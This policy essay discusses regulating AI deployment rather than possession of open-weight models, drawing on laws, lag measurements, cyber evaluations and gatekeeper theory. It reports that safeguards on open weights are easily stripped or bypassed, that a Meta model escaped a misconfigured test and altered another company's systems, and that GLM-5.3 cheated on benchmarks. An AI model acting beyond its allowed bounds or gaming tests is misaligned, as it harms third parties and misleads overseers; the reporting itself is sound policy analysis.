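# Regulating the large-scale deployment of AI instead of its possession once capabilities have spread

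## What does it mean to regulate deployment at scale instead of possession?

Regulating AI deployment at scale means controlling firms that offer an AI capability to large numbers of people, while mostly leaving alone individuals who have the same capability on their own computers. The alternative is a possession rule, which forbids having something or requires a license for it, regardless of how the owner uses it. The choice between them became a practical one when AI developers began publishing models as files that anyone can download. A government may still be able to decide who can sell the capability to millions of people, even though it cannot decide who has the files.

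An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights until the model's output is good enough. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run the model. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an early essay against licensing AI models, called them "just a bunch of numbers" that people can copy and give to their friends for free.

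Some developers keep a model's weights private. Customers can use these closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, which can monitor use and cut a customer off. Other developers release open-weight models, such as Kimi from the Chinese startup Moonshot, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A capability often appears first in a closed model and later in an open-weight one, and the time between the two is called the diffusion lag.

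Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the model or make sure that its safeguards stay in place. These safeguards come mostly from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can undo that training. MacCarthy (2026) says in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this sometimes takes only minutes.

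MacCarthy also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban on published weights would be futile because they spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people who want the weights have to get them from a platform like Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models, or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and a US ban can reach those companies. Both are partly right, because a ban on repositories does nothing about copies already on people's disks but may do a good deal to limit access for the much larger number of people who have never downloaded one.

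### From training to private use

There are six steps between a developer's data centre and a user at home, and a legislature can regulate any of them. The numbers below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Step | Who acts, and roughly how many | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Tens of firms worldwide | A good deal: data centres, chip purchases, large payrolls |
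| Publishing the weights | Tens of developers for the strongest models, thousands for modified versions | The release itself, since publication is public, though not a leak or a theft |
| Storing and sharing the file | A few big repositories, and any number of private copies | Listings on the repositories, and very little of what passes between individuals |
| Hosting the model for others | A few very large cloud firms and perhaps hundreds of smaller ones | Registered companies, contracts, invoices, and usage logs where the host keeps them |
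| Building and selling a product | Tens of thousands of firms or more | Advertisements, app-store listings, payment accounts, complaints |
| Private use | Millions of people | Almost nothing, unless a victim complains or police search a device |

With a closed model, one firm often trains the model, stores it, runs it and sells access, so a rule addressed to that firm covers most of the chain. Buytaert points out that open weights split these roles among organisations that may have no dealings with one another. He would make each responsible for what it controls: the developer for testing and release, the repository for the file's origin and integrity, the product builder for permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse.

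The fifth step, productization, deserves the most attention because it turns a raw capability into something that ordinary people can find, pay for and use without skill. It also determines much of what the model can do. Buytaert gives the example of a coding tool in which a model writes a database command. Whether the command runs depends on the permissions that the tool's builder and the customer have set, not on the model's weights.

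Sellers need intermediaries such as app stores, web hosts, payment processors and search engines to reach the public. A chokepoint is a step that most of an activity must pass through and that few actors control, such as card payments or cloud hosting. A rule at a chokepoint is easier to enforce because the regulator has only a few firms to oversee. The risk is displacement, in which the activity moves to another place, supplier or method instead of shrinking. Buytaert would block a model's release only if release made catastrophic harm much easier than it already is, and if the block would reduce the danger instead of displacing access to another country or channel.

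### Where lawmakers have put the rule

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates supply. Article 1, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*, covers placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service, and using them. The Act's opening articles have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "making available" as supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it for the first time or for the supplier's own use.

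The definition of placing on the market covers models as well as finished systems, so a company that publishes weights as part of its business can fall under the Act before anyone builds a product. This applies even if the company gives the model away.

Article 2(10) exempts private individuals from the Act's obligations on "deployers" when they use an AI system in a purely personal, non-professional activity. In the Act, a deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, and a provider is the firm that develops and supplies it. Deployment in the sense used here, offering a capability to many users as a product or service, is closer to what the Act calls providing. The exemption covers only a person's duties as a user, so someone who tinkers with a model at home and then starts a business supplying the result becomes a provider like any other. Ordinary criminal law applies to them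 throughout.

The United Kingdom has made it a crime to possess one narrow class of tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or for facilitating their creation. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of model weights or a website can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person has a defence if he proves that he received the generator unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. An internet company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out.

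The offence was not yet usable in the summer of 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police, notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Under the Act's commencement section, section 72 takes effect on a day the Secretary of State appoints, and in late July the official text still labelled it "prospective".

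The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains why the Act bans possession of AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images, when the images were already illegal to make, possess and distribute. Offenders were taking off-the-shelf models, training them further on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the results to other offenders, and none of those models was illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, found one anonymous webpage linking to models of 128 named victims. A ban on selling alone would have left buyers free to keep the models.

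The possession rule is tolerable because it covers such a small class of models. Almost nobody has a good reason to own one, and Parliament wrote in defences for the few who do, such as crime investigators and the communications regulator Ofcom. The factsheet's assurance that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" depends on the words "made or adapted for use", which exclude a general image model that can produce illegal pictures but that nobody built or altered for that purpose. The same Act lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices on reasonable suspicion for a scan of about 15 seconds, but the scan looks only for abuse images already on a police database, so it would not detect a newly altered model.

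In section 99 of the same Act, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, Parliament regulated a related harm at a different step. The section makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, and its main offence does not mention possession.

US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, shortly after China's DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model. From 180 days after enactment, the bill would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", and exports of AI technology or intellectual property to China. Wilful violators would face a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, under an export-control statute in *Title 50* of the United States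 Code. Civil fines would run to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction.

The bill's wording bans importing Chinese AI, though press accounts often describe it as a ban on having it. Someone who had downloaded the DeepSeek file before the deadline would not be importing it afterwards, and a copy passed between two Americans would not cross a border. But the difference is small for a digital file, because most people get one by downloading it, often from abroad.

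The bill's definitions cause more trouble because they cover any technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, point out that its definition of AI covers practically all software. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building AI models, contains code from Chinese engineers, so an American company could hardly show that it had imported nothing from China. Gupta and Reddie also call the federal teams that would enforce the bill "threadbare". The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where the tracking site PolicySoup still listed it in July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Buytaert notes that by mid-2026 American officials were reportedly considering something closer to a deployment rule, which would restrict companies from using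 Chinese open-weight models.

### Use, deployment and possession

These examples involve three kinds of rule that public argument often confuses. A rule on use covers what a person does. British law, for example, punishes making an abuse image, whatever tool the offender used. A rule on deployment covers what a provider offers, and a prosecutor can prove a breach from the offer itself, even if no customer has done harm. A person breaks a rule on possession just by having the file on disk. Hawley's import ban is a rule on acquisition, the step before possession.

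Howard's essay shows how the term "usage" can blur the line between large-scale deployment and private use. It proposes regulating usage and leaving development free, where usage means making a model part of a working system, "especially a high risk system like medicine". That definition covers both a company selling diagnostic software to hospitals and a man at home who connects a model to his own email. The company has an address, customers and revenue, while the man has none relevant to regulation, so a law that treats them alike will either burden him for little gain or regulate the company too lightly.

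### Hard cases

A free tool with ten million users is deployed at scale even though nobody pays for it. A rule that covered only sales would miss it, along with services that make money from advertising or users' data. The EU definition covers it if the supplier acts in the course of a commercial activity, a term Article 3 does not define. A student who puts a tool online for fun and attracts ten million users is therefore a harder case than a company that does the same. Enforcement also depends on where the tool runs. If it runs on the student's servers, switching them off ends the service. If each user has downloaded a copy, an order against the student stops updates and new downloads, but the ten million users keep their copies.

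A paid tool with fifty customers is deployed, but not at scale. Under the EU Act, the first supply counts as placing on the market, so a tool with one customer already qualifies. A law with a numerical threshold (discussed in a later section) would exempt the fifty-customer tool, and whether that is wise depends on who the customers are. They might be hobbyists. If they are hospitals that use the tool to sort emergency patients, it affects far more than fifty people. They might also be the offenders described in the British factsheet, who need only a small market.

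A rule on commercial offers would not cover a company that runs a model only for its own staff, even if it has a hundred thousand employees. The EU drafters saw this gap and so defined "putting into service" to include a supplier's own use. Nor can the company claim an exemption meant for private individuals. Still, the regulator has little evidence of such use, because there is no advertisement, no price and no customer to complain.

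Internal use can also hurt outsiders. MacCarthy describes a cybersecurity test of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, that an outside testing firm had misconfigured. The model got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Howard argued in 2023 that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because models do harm only when someone uses them. But testing is a kind of use that happens during development, so a law aimed only at products would not have applied to that accident until the model went on sale.

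An individual who rents a cloud server to run an open-weight model for himself, with no product or customers, is a private user under the EU exemption. But unlike someone who runs the model on a home computer, he depends on a cloud provider that knows his account and can close it.

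## How soon do frontier AI capabilities reach individuals?

In 2026 the best open-weight models have mostly matched what closed models could do two to seven months earlier, and anyone could download them on the day of release. Few people can run them at home, though, because the largest need far more memory than a personal computer has. The last careful estimate for a single gaming card, from August 2025, put home users six to twelve months behind the most capable models available at the time.

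If a government orders the developer of a closed model to block a dangerous ability, the order works only during the diffusion lag, until someone publishes the weights of a model with the same ability and no block.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers test open and closed models on the same benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. They then find the date when a closed model first scored as high as the open model.

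In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The 8-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months, because 8 points also separate OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

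Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 151.6 points, which puts it between Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5) and GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0). Kimi was therefore five months behind if it is matched with Gemini and eight if it is matched with GPT-5. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi, 148 to 159, includes both of the other models' scores.

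The newest count, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), is of the days between a closed model's release and the publication of weights that scored no higher. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
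| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

In *Prediction*, published in June, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking lag on another Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He did not trust this extrapolation. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

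These counts start when the public can use a closed model, but its developer may have had it for much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. A government that learns of a new capability before release has more warning than these counts suggest.

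### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

In 2026, the best open models were about four to six months behind the frontier on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The owners of private benchmarks keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

The most likely reason is that developers of open models fit them more closely to public tests. Some fail to filter published questions out of their training data, and others build practice exercises that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks, which Cloutier and colleagues say is easy. Large closed laboratories also get more feedback from paying customers and depend less on benchmark scores to show progress. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks SemiAnalysis chose, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

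Part of the difference may come from the testing. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, so they test the open models through other hosting firms, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI has also had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and this may have helped closed models reach high scores early. But the private figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because people don't usually publish their real problems in advance for developers to train on.

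### The lag in hacking ability

Governments have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models most carefully for hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind closed models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

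The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and eight needed an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

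AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. The main one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

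AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it plans badly over long tasks, even when it has the hacking skills for the next step. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns against applying the result to other abilities.

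Open models were cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the actual costs may differ. Safeguards caused little difficulty. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, and AISI asked again.

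The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and agreed about its hacking ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability as closer to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows a much wider gap in one skill, developing exploits. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what the attacker wants.

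ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the US models gained full control of the target, which let them run any code on it, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

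On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. The US models were tested without the outer safeguards that their public versions keep on, so their scores show what the models can do, which may be more than customers can get from them. The evaluators called the results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

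Yet Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the difference. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so text collected from its models would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, the lag should be longest for the abilities that closed developers guard best.

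In mid-August, less than a month after the Kimi K3 evaluation, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026), more than twice GLM-5.2's score. Z.ai thought the model good enough at hacking to hold the weights back for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

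In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. It had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they had used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak when it was tested, and simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

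Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also rank GLM-5.3 at the top of open-weight models. How close it came to the frontier depends on the test. Barry places it six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Its scores may overstate its ability, since the security firm Irregular found that it reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

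### Downloading a model and running it

A person with enough disk space and time can download a model of any size, but running it at a useful speed requires holding its weights in fast memory, usually the memory on a graphics card. The memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers usually publish weights at 8 or 16 bits per parameter, and users often round them to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality.

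At 0.5 bytes per parameter, a model with 40 billion parameters needs 20 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 1.4 TB.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 32 GB cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| 40 billion | 80 GB | 20 GB | 1 |
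| 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB | 4 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 44 |

At $2,500 each, 44 cards would cost $110,000, not including the machines to hold them. A hobbyist can instead leave the weights on disk and read them as needed. This is very slow, even though many large models use only part of their weights for each token. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, the computer has to read 25 GB for each one, which would take about three and a half seconds on a fast disk that reads 7 GB per second. At that rate, a million tokens would take about six weeks.

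Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that anyone with a single RTX 5090 graphics card could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index by Artificial Analysis, where OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer.

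That estimate is now more than a year old. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a newer comparison by hardware, which suggests a wide gap for home users. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the best open model of any size was three points behind the leading closed model, the best that could run on one server was ten points behind, and the best that could run on one graphics processor was 23 points behind. Mozilla does not convert these points into months. The gap for home users could be wider still, because a single graphics processor can mean a data-centre chip with far more memory than a gaming card.

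Most people who want to use a large open model will therefore rent a server to run it or pay a hosting firm per token. According to AISI's figures, an attempted attack on a simulated company network costs less than $50, so the price will stop very few of them. A later section discusses whether the law should make hosts responsible for such customers.

### The argument that frontier ability will spread to everyone

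Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that AI ability will reach people with little money even if the richest companies keep raising their spending. They reason from diminishing returns. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text, so a lower loss is better. An established scaling law relates it to the computation C used in training:

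L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More computation cannot reduce the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much computation removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

They then compare a leading company with someone who spends $1,000 on training a model, whatever the year. Each year, better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, so the small trainer's effective computation grows about fourfold. The company gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its effective computation grows about fourteenfold. If both start with $1,000, the company's lead in loss rises to about 0.20 after a little over three years. The lead then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because the company's loss is approaching the floor while the small trainer's can still improve.

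People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of nine each year, so a user on a fixed budget can soon afford the largest model there is.

Their equations also imply that the company's lead in quality shrinks while the small trainer's lag in time keeps growing. He needs about 1.9 years to make up each year of the company's progress, so he matches its fifth-year model in about year ten and its tenth-year model in about year nineteen. The growing lag hardly matters for everyday uses, because two models with nearly the same loss will do about equally well. It matters for a dangerous ability that appears at a threshold, such as writing a working exploit, because a regulator needs to know when people will reach it.

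The evidence in the paper is thin, as Gundlach and colleagues admit. The gap between the best models and cheap hosted ones narrowed quickly on one benchmark. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to hold steady or widen, though they call those data inconclusive. The number of parameters usually limits which models someone can run at home.

They are also unsure that the argument holds for models that learn by trial and reward or from AI-generated data, because such models no longer just imitate a fixed body of human text. Contests, such as breaking into a defended network, are another doubtful case because a small advantage can decide who wins.

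They describe a "governance window" for regulators, a period in which a few firms are far ahead of everyone else and rules can target those firms. Afterwards, they would have governments either monitor far more systems or regulate other things, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. Their list does not include the sale of AI products.

### Why the lag might grow

New training methods have reopened the gap between closed and open models before. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, and in each a closed laboratory jumped ahead with a new method that others then copied. Open developers took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023. They needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the current era of AI agents.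 SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. For example, open developers took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out weeks after Opus 4.5.

Closed developers could also make copying harder by stopping outsiders from collecting a model's outputs, or by giving the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Computing power is another constraint. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. If he is right, stricter enforcement might slow Moonshot's next model.

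The lag also depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch's table lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, but it was not obliged to publish them at all. Without the leading Chinese companies' models, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index would be Amazon's Ergo, and the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93.

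## Why might a rule on selling work where a rule on owning fails?

A seller has to let customers find it and pay it, so a regulator can usually find it too. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home does not need anyone to find them. If most people who might misuse an AI capability will get it from a business, a government can prevent most of the harm by controlling those businesses, even though it cannot recall models people have already downloaded.

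### The argument and its weak points

The argument assumes that sellers are few and visible, and that they have assets and customers to lose. An undercover buyer can find a seller the same way a customer does, and a firm with assets can pay a fine. But the people who sell forbidden things are rarely large companies. Anyone can set up a website that sells access to a model, under a false name and from another country, and tens of thousands of firms already build lawful products on AI models. The assumptions hold better for the card networks, app stores and cloud companies that sellers depend on.

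A rule on selling also depends on most users wanting convenience and not assembling a tool themselves. Brookings' *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper. Criminals also buy ready-made parts. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes an underground economy in which specialists sell components and other criminals combine dozens of them.

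The market figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Brookings attributes them to closed providers locking in developers. A convenient tool also does not need a seller. If a volunteer packages an open-weight model in a free program that installs with one click, people with no skill can do what only hobbyists could do before. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Building a complicated scaffold takes expertise and computing power, but the method spreads freely once somebody knows it.

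The next assumption is that the convenience-seeking majority causes most of the harm. This is plausible for harms made up of many small cases, such as fake intimate images of classmates. It is much less so where a few skilled people can do great damage, since one attack on a hospital's network may do more harm than thousands of petty frauds. A later section covers harms that one person can cause without selling anything.

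If all this is true, regulating sellers should remove most of the harm, unless their customers go elsewhere. Suppose 90% of the harm from some capability comes through commercial products, and a rule shuts them all down. Total harm falls by 63% if 30% of the harm from those products reappears through other channels, but by only 18% if 80% does.

### The enforcement arithmetic

A penalty deters someone who weighs costs against benefits when

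chance of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people privately hold a forbidden model worth $100 a year to each of them, and that the police can bring 50 cases a year. Each holder's annual chance of prosecution is 0.005%, so the penalty has to exceed $2 million ($100 divided by 0.00005) to deter him. No court is likely to impose that for a $100 gain, and few people could pay it. If a typical holder can pay at most $50,000, his expected penalty is $2.50 a year, and the police would need to bring more than 2,000 cases a year to deter him.

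Fifty cases are enough to reach all 20 firms, and a fine slightly larger than the gain would deter them. But a company with good lawyers is more expensive to prosecute than a private person, so the second row of the table assumes that the same budget pays for only five cases against firms.

| Target | Number | Cases a year | Chance of a case | Yearly gain to each | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
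| Private holders | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.005% | $100 | Over $2 million |
| Established firms | 20 | 5 | 25% | $5 million | Over $20 million |
| Small anonymous websites | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% | $20,000 | Over $800,000 |

An established firm might survive a $20 million fine, but the regulator can also order it to stop selling, which takes away the gain. The last row shows the case where the firms leave the market and small websites replace them. The penalty then has to be 40 times the gain, and the regulator has to collect it from owners who hide their names.

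People do not know the odds this precisely, and many obey the law without calculating anything. Police can also raise the odds of catching the worst offenders by starting from victims' complaints. A possession offence may be worth having even if it deters few people, because it gives police a charge when they find the file during another investigation. Britain's offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images could serve this purpose.

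### Elephants, mice and gatekeepers

The law professor Peter Swire described the difference between the rows of that table long before generative AI. Swire (1998), in *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*, divided the organisations and people active on the internet into elephants and mice. Elephants are large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful but cannot hide, so they will probably have to comply with a law once it passes. Mice are small and mobile, like a pornography site that moves offshore or reopens as soon as a host expels it.

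Swire (2005), in *Elephants and mice revisited*, added that one mouse is hard to stop and there is rarely only one. He cited the flood of spam email at the time, along with virus writers and people who illegally copied songs. A person running a downloaded model at home is harder to catch than any of these, because spam at least has to reach strangers.

Swire's main question in 2005 was why courts had seen so few disputes about which country's law applied online, when any visit to a website could cause one. Part of his answer was that some defendants were out of the courts' reach. But for ordinary sales to consumers, the decisive reason was that self-regulatory and other systems, including some run by private firms, had dealt with the conflicts before they reached a judge.

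Small operators who are hard to catch often depend on large firms that are easy to find. The law professor Jack Goldsmith pointed out in *Against Cyberanarchy* that a country's internet rules apply mainly to service providers and users who are physically present there. The rules affect people abroad indirectly, to the extent that they need those providers. A regulator who cannot find a website's owner may therefore be able to reach the firm that hosts the site or processes its payments.

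Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) had already analysed this strategy for law in general. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. Accountants and lawyers can face liability for their clients' frauds, for example, and legislators at the time were proposing sanctions for employers who hired illegal immigrants. The law still punishes the wrongdoer if it can, but it also gives someone whose help he needs a reason to refuse.

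A gatekeeper gains much less from a bad customer than the customer does. If a payment firm charges a seller 10% of revenue, dropping the seller costs the firm only that 10%, so a modest penalty may be enough to make it do so. For the same reason, gatekeepers tend to refuse lawful customers who look risky.

Kraakman's definition implies that the gatekeeper must be able to recognise the misconduct and that the wrongdoer must have trouble finding another gatekeeper. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which discusses corporate fraud, adds a stricter test. Gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the individuals and companies responsible, which is difficult to establish. It would often fail this test when the wrongdoer is a large AI company with offices in the country, because a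 regulator can fine the company directly. It would pass more easily when the wrongdoer is an anonymous website.

Enforcement through private firms also raises a problem of accountability. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Rory Van Loo studies American regulators who require firms to inspect their business partners and punish violations. He thinks this gives short-staffed agencies promising tools, but that a badly designed system would give private firms wide powers for which they answer to nobody. A seller cut off by a bank has no trial and may never learn why.

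### Following the money behind spam

The best measurements of a payment chokepoint come from research on spam. In USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, traces the research to a history of the drug war he had been reading. According to that history, governments failed to reduce the drug supply partly because they poorly understood the economics of distribution. Savage concluded that computer security researchers understood the economics of online crime no better.

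For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Savage and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and bought some of the goods. One email for Viagra led to a web server in Brazil, whose address came from a name server in China. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

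Affiliate programs ran most of these shops. They supply the website, take payment, arrange delivery, and pay independent spammers a commission, often around 40%, to bring in customers. The researchers identified the seller's bank for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, weighted by the volume of spam.

Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but sellers could easily switch suppliers. One company had registered almost 40% of the domain names advertised, yet there were about 900 accredited registrars for the main types of domain, and names bought in bulk could cost less than a dollar each. There were thousands of hosts, and hosting started at about $30 a month. Pill suppliers also seemed plentiful.

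A bank was much harder to replace. A shop needs a merchant account to take cards, and the researchers could not find a provider willing to open one in less than five days. Direct accounts could take weeks. The bank or processor also held back part of a high-risk seller's revenue and could keep it if there was trouble. During four more months of purchases, many programs changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

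Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), written soon after the study, warned against expecting these closures to end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam did not directly sell anything. By then, DnB Nord, the Norwegian parent of a Latvian bank in the study, had dropped its customer.

### When card networks cut sellers off

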